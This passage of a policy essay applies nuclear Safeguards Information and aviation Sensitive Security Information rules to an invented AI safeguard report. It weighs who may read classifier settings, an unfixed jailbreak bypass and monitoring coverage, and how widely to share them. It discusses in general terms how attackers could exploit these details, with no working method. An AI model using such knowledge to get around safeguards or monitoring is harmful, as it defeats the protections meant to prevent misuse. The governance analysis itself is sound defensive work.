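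None of the eight items in the invented safeguard report is SGI, because section 147 covers only information about nuclear security. To test the definition on them, suppose Congress passed a similar law for AI. It would cover information that specifically identifies a developer's detailed measures against misuse, if disclosing it could reasonably be expected to cause significant harm by significantly increasing the likelihood of serious misuse.

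| Item | Nearest entry in the NRC's list | Result under the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | Adversary characteristics document | Does not qualify in outline; details disputable |
| 2. Protective layers | None, since users can discern them | Does not qualify |
| 3. Classifier settings | Alarm layouts | Qualifies |
| 4. Red-team effort and results | Inspection reports | Transcripts of successful attacks qualify; totals do not |
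| 5. Unfixed bypass | Uncorrected weaknesses | Qualifies |
| 6. Fixed bypass | Corrected weaknesses | Disputable |
| 7. Monitoring and response time | Size and arrival times of response forces | Coverage probably qualifies; response time disputable |
| 8. Argument about remaining risk | Engineering and safety analyses | Does not qualify, except for passages that repeat protected details |

Item 1, the threat model, describes attackers, not the developer's measures, so on a strict reading it falls outside the definition. The NRC splits the nuclear equivalent between a public regulation, which describes the attack a plant must withstand, and the adversary characteristics document, which is SGI. A developer could likewise disclose that it planned for lone attackers and small criminal groups, and argue for protecting its exact assumptions about their skills and money.

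**Item 2.** The list of layers is not detailed, and anyone can work it out by using the model. It would therefore fail a test in a parallel law for the Energy Department's defence programmes, which lets the energy secretary consider how likely theft or sabotage would be if the information had never been available.

The classifier settings in item 3 are specific and detailed, but some would help an attacker more than others. The score at which the classifier blocks a request is of limited use to an attacker who can't see how it scores their own requests. A list of the topics and languages it doesn't cover would show them where to start. The duty to apply minimum restrictions would require the developer to consider these details separately.

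In item 4, the totals describe the test without detailing the measures, but transcripts of the successful attacks qualify for protection, at least until the developer fixes both bypasses.

Item 5, the unfixed bypass, meets the harm test more clearly than any other item, but it fits the wording of section 147 less well because that section refers to security measures, and a bypass is a flaw in a measure. The NRC's rules close this gap by listing uncorrected weaknesses. A law for AI should also name weaknesses expressly, so that protection for the most dangerous item does not depend on how a court reads the word "measures".

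**Item 6.** The bypass no longer works on this model, but the report also explains the fix, which is still in use. A reader who understands the fix might find a way around it, so the developer might be able to release its account of the bypass before its account of the fix. Whether it is safe to release even the account of the bypass depends on whether other developers' models have the same weakness.

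In Item 7, the figure for business traffic probably qualifies, because attackers could use it to find the least-monitored route. The six-hour response time is closer to the arrival times the NRC protects, but it helps only an attacker who can finish within six hours.

The NRC's current public rules require a power reactor's protective strategy to have at least ten armed responders, while the size of the force at each site is SGI. An AI regulator could similarly publish a minimum level of monitoring and keep each developer's actual figures restricted. The proposed rewrite of the NRC rules would remove the minimum of ten and let each licensee determine its own number, so the public would lose that benchmark.

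**Item 8.** The argument would stay public under the entry for engineering and safety analyses, apart from passages that repeat protected details from items 3, 5 or 7. But the NRC protects a site's complete physical security plan under a different entry, and a developer could claim that its safeguard report is the AI equivalent, which would cover all eight items. To prevent this, an AI rule should list types of information, not whole documents.

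### What a narrow definition costs

A narrow definition leaves some dangerous information unprotected. If a researcher described a general method for defeating the safeguards on several developers' models without naming the developers, the AI version of section 147 would not cover the description, because it would not specifically identify any developer's measures. The description could still do more damage than item 5. Attack tools that an outside testing company builds for its own use might also fall outside the definition, because they are not the developer's measures.

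A statute's list of harms can also leave gaps. Section 147 names theft, diversion and sabotage, which is reasonable for nuclear material. An AI law that named only cyberattacks would protect the invented report but not a similar report about biological weapons. The phrase "serious misuse" would cover both, but officials and developers could more easily interpret it too broadly.

The regulator could close some of these gaps more easily if it could extend protection by order, as the NRC can for new types of facility. The order should have to meet the same harm test, and the regulator should have to explain it to lawmakers, as section 147 requires.

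Gaps in the strict definition also encourage people to use looser labels. A developer that fails to protect its threat model under that definition can still call it confidential business information, and a regulator holding a copy may be able to withhold it under Exemption 4 without finding any security harm. The strict definition would then govern only the few items that obviously qualify, while disputable ones stayed secret for commercial reasons. A scheme could reduce this by requiring the same record for both labels, stating who made the decision, the date, the passage concerned and the harm they expect from its release.

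## Admitting outside reviewers: vetting and need to know

Once a scheme has defined which passages of a safeguard report it protects, it must decide who may read them. The NRC's experience is useful here because some of its readers are people it would not have chosen. Most people who read SGI work for a plant, a contractor or a government, but a group opposing a plant's license can also ask to see it.

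### Becoming an SGI reader

The Code of Federal Regulations requires anyone who reads the protected information to have an established need to know, an FBI criminal-history check and a finding that they are trustworthy and reliable. The person responsible for protecting the information decides whether plant staff and contractors need it for their jobs.

For the criminal-history check, the applicant gives fingerprints and the FBI returns any record it holds. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the licensee to explain what the fingerprints are for and how the applicant can correct the record or add an explanation. The licensee may not refuse access solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal, or use the record to discriminate by national origin. People who left on good terms and return to the same company within 365 days do not need to give fingerprints again.

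The trustworthiness finding is a broader judgement about whether giving the applicant the information would create an unreasonable risk. It draws on at least the applicant's criminal record, employment history, education and personal references. This is a much lighter inquiry than the investigation for a Top Secret clearance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Relief from fingerprinting, identification and criminal history records checks* exempts some people from the checks because of the office they hold. It covers members of Congress, state governors, police officers and federal employees whom the government has already fingerprinted, among others. When it revised the rules, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) explained that it shares Safeguards Information (SGI) with lawmakers and police as well as licensees because it considers this part of its security mission. Office-holders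 still have to show a need to know.

### How opponents of a licence get access

Opponents of a licence can ask the NRC for a hearing, but they must submit contentions, which are specific objections with supporting facts. An objection to a plant's security may be impossible to support without SGI. The NRC therefore attaches a standard access order to hearing notices in cases that involve protected documents, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026), which concerns a uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky. The order also covers the looser category, SUNSI. For SGI, its timetable runs as follows:

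| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The NRC publishes the hearing notice and the access order |
| 10 | Deadline for requesting access |
| 20 | NRC staff decide whether the requester probably has a right to take part and has shown a need to know |
| 25 | Deadline for challenging a refusal |
| 60 | Deadline for requesting a hearing and filing contentions that do not depend on protected documents |
| 190 | Deadline for staff to finish the background checks and ask for a protective order |
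| 205 | Deadline for challenging a finding that a reader is not trustworthy |
| 25 days after receiving the documents | Deadline for contentions based on them |

Outside groups have ten days to request access to documents. When a company applied to make a new type of reactor fuel in Richland, Washington, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) published its notice on 2 October and required access requests by 14 October, the first working day after the ten days ended. Hearing requests were due on 1 December. A local group that read the notice two weeks after publication would have been too late to request documents, unless it could show good cause.

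A request for access to Safeguards Information must describe how the licence could harm the requester and name everyone who would read the information, including experts and assistants. For each reader, it must explain why the information is necessary for a specific contention and show that the reader has the technical knowledge to use it. Each reader must submit a background questionnaire, fingerprint cards and a fee of a few hundred dollars. The requester also needs a lawyer and an expert who can be ready within ten days, and each will probably cost more than the fee.

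The need-to-know showing is partly circular, because requesters must explain why they need a document before they have read it. Someone who suspects that a plant has too few guards at night can say so, but outsiders cannot ask about a weakness they have not imagined. AI reviewers would face the same problem with the unfixed bypass (item 5), which they could not ask for unless they knew it existed. A scheme could avoid this by giving every reviewer a list of the report's restricted passages, with a neutral description of each.

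If the staff approve the request, the reader signs a non-disclosure affidavit under a protective order, which an adjudicator issues and can enforce. The reader must also store the documents as the SGI rules require, and NRC staff inspect the storage first. A group without a suitable container can read the documents at an approved site instead.

Requesters can appeal a refusal to the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, and then to the Commission. The company can also challenge a decision to grant access. NRC staff decide who has a need to know if they have a copy of the information, and the person who created it decides if no one else holds it. Because the company has usually sent its security plan to the NRC, it doesn't rule on its critics' access in most licensing cases. An AI scheme should follow the same rule, since a developer that decides who needs to see item 5 has an obvious reason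 to refuse everyone.

A new hearing rule may make the SGI timetable unworkable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) proposed the rule in March to meet the president's licensing deadlines, and the final version applies to cases the NRC announces from 3 December 2026. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC expects to finish standard and focused cases in about 11 to 13.5 months and expedited ones in under six. If the access timetable stays the same, staff could still be checking a reader's background on day 190, after an expedited case would have ended.

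In longer cases, new issues raised after a "Standard Hearing Completion Date" must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. An opponent who receives SGI late could miss this date through no fault of their own. However, the NRC dropped a proposal to make opponents argue the merits of their contentions before it decided whether to admit them, which would have been especially hard for people still waiting for documents.

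### What opponents have obtained

The NRC does not appear to publish a count of SGI requests under the access order, so it is hard to say how often opponents use the order or succeed. The best-known litigation shows how difficult it can be for outsiders to contest a security judgement.

In 1977, during a dispute over the operating licence for California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, NRC adjudicators ruled that San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group opposed to the plant, could have the relevant parts of its security plan, but only under a protective order and through an expert qualified to assess them. The present requirement for technical knowledge follows the same approach.

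The group later challenged a plan to store spent fuel at the site. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the NRC could not refuse outright to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. NRC staff then assessed the effects and concluded that they would not be significant. Because the staff had relied partly on protected information, the group asked for a closed hearing to test their choice of attack scenarios, but the Commission refused. In 2011 the same court upheld the refusal, finding that neither the Atomic Energy Act nor environmental or administrative law required the NRC to hold one.

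That ruling concerned the right to a hearing, not the access order. It shows that a scheme can vet readers carefully and still give them no forum in which to use what they read, but it does not show that SGI requests usually fail. The group succeeded in 2006 with a public legal argument that needed no protected documents.

### What AI reviewers would see

Two papers from January 2026 propose scales with easily confused names for outside review of AI models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade what a reviewer receives, from AL1 to AL3. Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

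| Level | What it involves | When the papers would use it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Reviewers send requests to the model and read its answers, with minimal information about it | Minor updates and lower-risk models |
| AL2 | Reviewers also see some of the model's internal workings and receive substantial information | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Reviewers have full access to the model's internals, can retrain it and receive comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or when the release decision depends on the result |
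| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, which relies heavily on what the company provides | A baseline for frontier AI now |
| AAL-2 | An audit of the wider company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Stronger checks on the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
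| AAL-4 | An audit that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A high access level does not guarantee a high assurance level. A reviewer might receive every file the developer chose to share and still be unable to tell whether the developer withheld a failed test. The reviewer of the invented report needs to know whether the red team found any bypasses beyond the two in item 4. A longer report can't settle that, so the reviewer would have to question the testers or inspect their session logs.

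Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for tests of model capabilities, so they only partly fit reports on safeguards. An AL1 reviewer could check whether a known bypass works, but probably could not assess the classifier settings in item 3. An AL2 reviewer might receive those settings and the developer's own test results.

The paper also addresses the risks of wider access. Someone who can study the safety classifier learns how to get past it, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. The paper's proposed remedies include temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and reading rooms on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues think these measures can probably contain the risks, mainly because other industries use them. That is reasonable for documents, but a bypass may be short enough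 for a reader to memorize and take out of the reading room.

Time is a more immediate limit. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the NRC allows its staff 180 days to vet an SGI reader. An AI scheme would therefore have to keep a standing pool of reviewers vetted before a report arrives, as the 365-day rule on fingerprints does for returning plant staff. It could then decide need to know for each report within a day or two.

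### Embedded evaluators and auditor laws

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In a follow-up essay in November, Amodei proposed legislative principles that include independent evaluators, testing and auditing, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

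Embedding would help with the circular request, because an evaluator who sits near the safety team can hear about a bypass before anyone writes it up. But need to know is decided document by document, and an embedded evaluator's task isn't limited to particular documents. A developer could give the evaluator wide access to the safeguards team's work and log what the evaluator opens, while withholding unrelated material such as product plans. The evaluator will also come to depend on colleagues' goodwill, so the scheme would need fixed terms and a salary that the developer can't cut off.

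A pledge can also be withdrawn. Illinois's annual audits would give review a firmer legal footing, but they are too infrequent for item 5, which can change within a week, so the developer would need to call the auditor back after any major change. California's registry of auditors makes it easier to find out who offers audits. Being listed does not show that someone can keep a secret or has a reason to read a particular passage, so a safeguard scheme would still need its own vetting.

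### Who would vet, and how many could pass

According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, which relays a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources, the government already approves the trusted partners that get early access to powerful models, so Anthropic and OpenAI can no longer choose them alone. These partners use the models rather than review them, but the same officials could plausibly be asked to approve reviewers too.

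That would save work, but it would let the government exclude critics of its own testing. The Commerce Department's testing centre has relevant expertise and agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, May 2026). But it has little money for a new job. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, WSOC-TV, 2026).

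It would be better to split the vetting between two bodies. A government office could run the criminal-record and background checks, which require access to official records but no knowledge of AI. An independent panel could decide who has the necessary expertise and need to know. A reviewer rejected by either body could appeal to an adjudicator. Developers could object to a particular reviewer if they gave a reason, such as recent work for a competitor, but they could not veto anyone.

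Nobody can say with confidence how many people would qualify. A check like the one for SGI would probably exclude few specialists, since most have clean records and employers who will vouch for them. Expertise and independence are harder to meet. The people best able to judge a safety classifier have often worked for a frontier developer or hope to, and Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods when people move between industry and auditing, which would shrink the pool further. They also say their plan depends partly on rapid growth in the number of auditors. For item 5, a scheme may need only a handful of readers per developer, but using the same readers for every developer would increase the risk that knowledge leaks between companies.

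### Foreign reviewers

In early September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, the British government's testing body. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that Washington would become the only place that reviewed frontier models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House asked both companies later that month not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly relied on Politico's unnamed sources, and neither company had responded to Kelly by publication. But a senior US official defended the practice to Politico, describing it as the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out".

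The request was only for a delay, and a government has some reason to examine a dangerous capability before a foreign agency does. But the delay may mean that AISI's findings come too late to affect the release. British testers also have more resources than their American counterparts, so the delay keeps out some of the people best able to find a flaw.

Export controls could exclude foreign reviewers even without a White House request. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* recounts that the directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models was an export control order. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. If officials decided that classifier settings or a bypass were controlled technology, a US testing firm might need a licence before its own French or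 Indian employee could see them.

The NRC is more selective. The people it exempts from SGI checks include certified inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and NRC-approved foreign officials who plan for or respond to nuclear emergencies. An AI regulator could similarly approve named staff at AISI under an agreement between the two governments. It would need a partner government to run background checks on private reviewers from abroad, since FBI records may contain little about someone who has never lived in the United States.

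British lawmakers want guaranteed access to AI. In July 2026, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that the UK could lose access to AI "at the whim of its partners". In November, the business committee's *Guardrails for Growth* found that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access and that AISI relies on voluntary cooperation. The report called for a separate regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

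Such a law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. It could not easily compel a US company to send a restricted report that the US government had told it to keep in the country, so the committee's request for international cooperation on model access matters as much as the new powers.

### Who would read each of the eight items

The table shows how need to know applies to the invented report. Technical reviewers test particular safeguards, while a lead reviewer judges the report as a whole. All have passed the same vetting.

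| Item | Readers | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | Everyone in outline; all reviewers in detail | Reviewers must know which attackers the developer planned for |
| 2. Protective layers | Everyone | Users can discover them |
| 3. Classifier settings | The lead reviewer and those testing the classifier | Read on the developer's systems |
| 4. Red-team effort and results | Everyone for the totals; technical reviewers and the lead for transcripts | Reviewers need the transcripts to judge whether the testing was serious |
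| 5. Unfixed bypass | The lead reviewer and one or two named testers | No copies; the regulator learns at once that it exists and how serious it is |
| 6. Fixed bypass | Technical reviewers and the lead | They check that the fix works and has no obvious way around it |
| 7. Monitoring and response time | Reviewers of monitoring and the lead | The lead compares it with item 5 |
| 8. Argument about remaining risk | Everyone, without protected passages; the lead reads it whole | The lead checks it against all the other items |

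The lead reviewer's wide access is a deliberate exception to strict need to know. If the scheme gave item 5 to one specialist and item 7 to another, neither would notice the compilation risk, and nobody could properly test the conclusion in item 8. The drawback is that one person holds everything an attacker would want. A developer could reduce this risk by letting the lead read items 3, 5 and 7 only on its premises, an arrangement Brundage and colleagues also suggest for especially sensitive material.

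A regulator should be able to read all eight items but may not want to store them all, since a copy that reaches a US agency becomes subject to FOIA. It could inspect items 3 and 5 on the developer's systems and keep a record of its findings.

### Accountability without speech

Suppose item 8 describes the unfixed bypass as difficult to use, but the lead reviewer finds that the bypass works in nearly every attempt. The reviewer tells the developer, which disagrees and leaves the model on sale. Whether the review achieves anything then depends on whom else the reviewer may tell.

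A reviewer bound only by a private non-disclosure agreement may have nobody they are allowed to tell about a problem. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant deep access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. Readers of that report can take OpenAI's control into account, but a reviewer whose contract forbids such a disclosure can't warn readers.

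A reviewer who reads SGI for an NRC hearing can't discuss it publicly, but can raise objections with a presiding officer who has authority over the outcome and may also read the protected documents. The company has to answer them. Barring reviewers from speaking publicly does less damage when they can speak to someone with the power to act. AI reviewers would need a similar right to take disputes to a regulator that could order a fix or suspend the model, which is close to what *Guardrails for Growth* recommends. Without such a regulator, a secret review mainly gives the developer advice, and may also lend it unearned credibility.

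A regulator can be wrong too, as San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace believed the NRC was. Reviewers should therefore also be free to publish, without anyone's approval, that the review took place, how long it lasted, what they requested but did not receive, and whether they accept the developer's conclusion. The developer could object to a passage only by showing that it meets the definition of protected information, and an adjudicator would decide within days.

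The strongest objection is that a public "no" would tell attackers that a serious weakness remains unfixed. That risk is real, but a verdict on the whole report reveals much less than a description of item 5. The regulator could also ask the reviewer to withhold the verdict for a short fixed period while the developer repairs the model. If the developer could extend that period at will, it would regain its veto.

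Reviewers also risk losing the right to discuss what they already knew. In 1980, in the Diablo Canyon case, NRC adjudicators held that a protective order could not stop people from publishing information they had obtained outside the hearing. An AI contract should contain the same limit, because a researcher may find a bypass through the public app and later read about it in item 5. Before opening the restricted report, the reviewer could give the regulator a dated, sealed account of their own findings so that the developer could not later claim them as its secrets.

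## Sharing across an industry: aviation Sensitive Security Information

Besides the outside reviewers who judge a safeguard report, other companies may need parts of it in order to act on the information. A business that builds a product on the model might have to block a known bypass, and a rival developer might have to check whether the same bypass works on its own model. The NRC's access procedure can take months, which would be far too slow for these companies.

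Sensitive Security Information (SSI) is a better starting point, because the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses it to send instructions to a whole industry. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) called SSI "primarily an information management tool" in its reply to *Transportation Security Administration* (2005), a Government Accountability Office audit. TSA could give detailed procedures to 45,000 airport screeners without requiring security clearances or the approved safes that classified papers need. DHS regarded protection from FOIA as a small part of the system.

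### The sixteen categories

Under 49 USC 114(r), TSA must prohibit disclosure of information from its security work if it decides that disclosure would invade someone's privacy without good reason, reveal trade secrets or other confidential information, or be "detrimental to the security of transportation". The harm does not have to be significant, whereas for nuclear Safeguards Information (SGI) it does. The prohibition overrides FOIA. TSA's rule is 49 CFR part 1520. The Department of Transportation's parallel rule, part 15, uses harm to transportation safety as the test instead, according to the National Archives' *CUI Category*.

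The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) lists sixteen categories, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | Categories | Nearest items in the invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and instructions | Security programmes and plans; security directives; information circulars, which warn of threats | The whole report |
| Weaknesses | Vulnerability assessments; details of inspections and investigations | 4, 5 and 6 |
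| Attackers | Threat information held by the federal government | 1 |
| Defences | Equipment specifications; security measures; screening information; security of critical federal data systems | 3, 4 and 7 |
| People and assets | Training materials; identities of certain security staff; lists of critical assets | None |
| Business and research | Confidential business information; research and development | Any item the developer keeps private |
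| Catch-all | Other information that TSA or the transportation secretary determines is SSI | Any |

DHS said in 2005 that only seven senior officials could use the catch-all, which looks like the category most open to abuse. It also said that each use needed a written explanation and that TSA had applied the category to just four items of information. According to GAO, TSA treated four other categories as automatic and the remaining eleven as matters of judgement, which any TSA employee could decide.

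A list like this would protect much more of a safeguard report than the nuclear definition. SSI covers an entire security programme, so a developer could claim that its whole report qualifies, including the list of protective layers (item 2). SSI also covers test data from screening systems, which could include the red-team totals in item 4. An AI scheme could copy the way SSI is shared without copying this list.

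When TSA finds a security violation, it withholds the airport's name and a description of the violation for 12 months and then releases them, but it never releases the specific gate or other location. An AI regulator could borrow this approach by disclosing after a year that a model's safeguards could once be bypassed, while keeping the method private.

### Covered persons and their duties

The rule binds "covered persons", who include airports, airlines, cargo screening companies, ship operators (including foreign ones), airline reservation systems and researchers on government-approved projects. Trade associations qualify if they represent covered persons and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The status extends to employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, so an airline's security consultant must still protect SSI after the contract ends.

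Covered persons may read only the specific information they need to carry out, supervise or train for approved security work, or to give a covered person legal or technical advice on it. An airline therefore gets the directives it has to follow but is not automatically entitled to see a competitor's security plan. DHS can also restrict a particular document to named people or groups.

TSA may choose to require a background check. Holders must lock SSI away when they are not using it, and a locked desk is enough. Every page must carry the SSI label at the top and a warning at the bottom. Anyone who receives an unmarked record must mark it and tell the sender. Holders must destroy SSI once they no longer need it. If they learn that it has reached unauthorised people, they must promptly tell the government.

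TSA can impose a civil penalty or order someone to retrieve a document or stop disclosing it. The rule does not mention prison. It also doesn't clearly bind a journalist who obtains a leaked copy, because its list of covered persons doesn't include people without a need to know, whereas the SGI rules bind anyone who acquires the information.

### Review, redaction and appeal

An SSI marking is only a first judgement. If an outsider asks an airline for a marked document, the airline must refer the request to TSA. TSA's SSI Office, set up in February 2005, then compares the contents with the sixteen categories and current guidance. By 2007 the office had a nine-step process, run through a database that prevented analysts from skipping steps, and a senior analyst had to approve any release. TSA can redact the SSI and release the rest of the record if the rest is not exempt.

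GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Processes for Designating and Releasing Sensitive Security Information* (2007) counted 490 requests for review between February 2006 and January 2007. In the first four months of 2007, 62 per cent of requests came from government bodies, 30 per cent from FOIA requesters and 8 per cent from people involved in lawsuits. According to TSA's records, it answered 92 per cent of requests within its target of 7 to 14 days.

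Anyone challenging TSA's final designation of information as SSI must go to a federal court of appeals, not a trial court, because courts treat the designation as an order under 49 USC 46110, the general law on challenges to aviation and transport-security orders. The challenger normally has 60 days, and the court accepts TSA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. Someone requesting nuclear information is better placed, since a trial judge in a FOIA case considers the agency's refusal afresh. An AI scheme would do better to follow the nuclear model of review, at least for disputable items such as the details of the threat model.

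### Section 525: old records and civil lawsuits

On 4 October 2006, Congress tried to loosen the system through section 525 of *Public Law 109–295* (2006). The section made SSI more than three years old available on request, unless it formed part of a current plan or directive or contained current information in one of twelve listed categories. DHS could still withhold a record that passed this test if it gave a "rational reason" in writing. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text expected that reason to describe a specific risk to the transport system, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 5441, Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2007* (2006).

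The House had wanted records to lose protection automatically after three years, but the White House strongly opposed this, as the Federation of American Scientists' *House moves to limit sensitive* reported. Under the compromise, the three-year mark made very little difference. TSA officials told GAO in 2007 that they reviewed new and old records in the same way, based on content. That is a reasonable approach to a screening procedure still in use.

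The second change mattered more. Before 2006, TSA let judges read SSI in private but refused it to opposing parties who had no need to know. Relatives of people killed on 11 September 2001 had sued airlines over their security, and *New law will alter handling sensitive information* (2006), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, blamed TSA's refusals for the case's slow progress.

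Section 525 lets a party in a federal trial court read SSI if it shows a substantial need and can't get equivalent information without undue hardship. The negotiators expected a one-month delay to count as hardship. The judge must issue a protective order, and the reader, usually a lawyer, must pass a criminal-history and terrorism check. TSA can still block access by showing that the reader or the information presents a risk of harm to the nation. An order granting access can be appealed immediately, but the section doesn't provide for an immediate appeal when a request is denied. A reader who breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for each violation.

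GAO found in 2007 that the check took about three weeks once the applicant had paid, completed a questionnaire and given fingerprints. The NRC's timetable allows 180 days. TSA also accepts some checks that people have already passed, including the one for its PreCheck airport programme. TSA estimates in *Sensitive Security Information Threat Assessments* that 263 people a year apply through this vetting process, including about seven litigants and 206 bidders for TSA contracts. Only 22 of the 263 need new fingerprints.

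### A watchlist lawsuit

In Massachusetts, for example, Mohamed Khairullah and others sued the government over its terrorist watchlist. The government asked to move the case to another court. In its public brief it cited convenience, but in a second brief, which it showed only to the judge, it argued that at least one plaintiff had no right to sue.

On 31 January 2025, in *Khairullah v. McHenry*, Mastroianni (2025) refused to decide the point in secret. He agreed with the government that a person's watchlist status is SSI, and rejected the plaintiffs' argument that SSI must originate with TSA. But he found that the plaintiffs had a substantial need for the evidence and no other way to get it, because the government has a general policy of not disclosing anyone's status. He ordered their lawyers to apply for the background checks and told both sides to work out a protective order that would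 limit the material to the lawyers.

The judge gave heavy weight to the fact that the government was trying to use the secret evidence to win its motion as well as keep it private. An order that lets only lawyers see the evidence still leaves a problem, because a lawyer might learn whether a client is on the list and be unable to tell him.

Similar disputes could arise over AI safeguards. A company whose network was attacked with a model's help might sue the developer and ask for the open bypass (item 5) and the monitoring figures (item 7). Under a rule like section 525, the company's lawyer and a technical expert could read them after a short check. The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information regime would be much worse for the company, which would need the developer's consent.

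### What the auditors found

GAO's 2005 audit found that TSA had no written criteria for designating SSI beyond the regulation, and did not track how many documents it had designated or how many employees were designating them. A document could remain SSI forever unless someone asked for it. TSA had also marked some of its answers to a House subcommittee as SSI a month after treating the same information as not sensitive. In an internal memo from October 2004, TSA described its identification of SSI as "ad-hoc" and acknowledged that people outside the agency had mishandled SSI.

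DHS accepted the recommendations but disputed the reasoning. It argued that limiting who could mark documents would create a bottleneck, and that a wrong mark did no harm inside TSA because the FOIA review would correct it. GAO replied that the public might not know a document existed, and that the time and expense of a request could deter people. GAO's argument is stronger, and it applies even more to a private developer. Nobody can send a FOIA request to a company, so a mistaken label on a safeguard report might never be corrected.

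The follow-up audit of November 2007 found that TSA had acted on all four recommendations. The agency had written guides with examples for each category, appointed SSI coordinators and trained more than 90 per cent of its staff. In 2006, DHS had given Congress a list of documents it considered SSI in their entirety. After TSA updated its policies, 282 of its documents on that list, all from a three-month reporting period, no longer qualified for complete protection.

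GAO checked whether TSA had suitable controls, mostly through documents and interviews, and did not test a sample of labels itself. The SSI Office was not responsible for how other DHS agencies used the label, unless they asked for help with a request. The label has been central to disputes over TSA's firing of the air marshal Robert MacLean and its redactions in an airport audit. In 2009, Congress barred officials from using the label to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment.

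### Covered persons for an AI model

Four groups outside an AI model's developer could need restricted information to act. A cloud host runs the model on its servers and may sell access to it. A deployer builds a product on the model. The other two are red-team contractors and rival developers, whose own models may have the same weakness.

| Covered person | Restricted items it needs | What it should not get |
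|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | 7, for traffic through its own service; 3, if it runs the classifier | The method in 5 or 6 |
| Deployer | 7, for its own traffic; a warning and instructions based on 5 and 6 | The method in 5 or 6; 3; the overall figures in 7 |
| Red-team contractor | 1 and 4 in detail; 5 and 6 to test whether a fix works; 3 after a first round without it | 7, unless it is testing the monitoring |
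| Rival developer | 5, if the bypass works on its model; the relevant part of 6 | 3 and 7; commercial details |

None of these groups needs the full argument in item 8, because they aren't deciding whether the developer should have released the model.

Each deployer needs to know whether the developer monitors its traffic, since the deployer may have to do the monitoring itself if not, but it doesn't need to know that the developer monitors a fifth of business traffic overall.

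The contractor should do its first round of testing without the classifier settings, because a real attacker wouldn't have them. It could then read item 3 and look for weaknesses that outsiders might take longer to find. TSA's rules for contract bidders would fit here. Under those rules, each company must certify that its staff have had training, every reader signs a non-disclosure agreement, and a senior official takes responsibility for compliance.

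An airline needs an approved security programme, but someone with a credit card may be able to become a deployer in minutes. If every business customer counted as a covered person, an attacker could qualify by opening an account. Restricted warnings should therefore go only to deployers who have signed an agreement and whose identity the developer has verified.

### How widely to share an open bypass

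Leaks become more likely with every reader. If each reader has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the bypass before the developer fixes it, the chance of at least one leak among *n* readers is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 1.2 per cent with 12 readers and 63 per cent with 1,000. With 45,000, the number of screeners in DHS's example, a leak is practically certain. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real readers aren't independent, because one careless email can expose a whole team's copy. But the result would hold for any similar figure.

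TSA can accept that risk because most screening procedures are useful to an attacker only in person, at an airport with other layers of security. Anyone with an internet connection could use item 5 from many accounts at once. Wide sharing therefore makes sense for warnings and instructions, which lose little value if they leak, but not for the method itself.

Sharing with rivals is harder to settle. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers exchange safeguard details, which would help a rival find and fix the same weakness in its own safeguards but would also give the classifier settings to companies whose only use for them would be copying. The SSI rule's need-to-know test would exclude most of this material, because the rival would have to show that it needed the specific information for its own security work.

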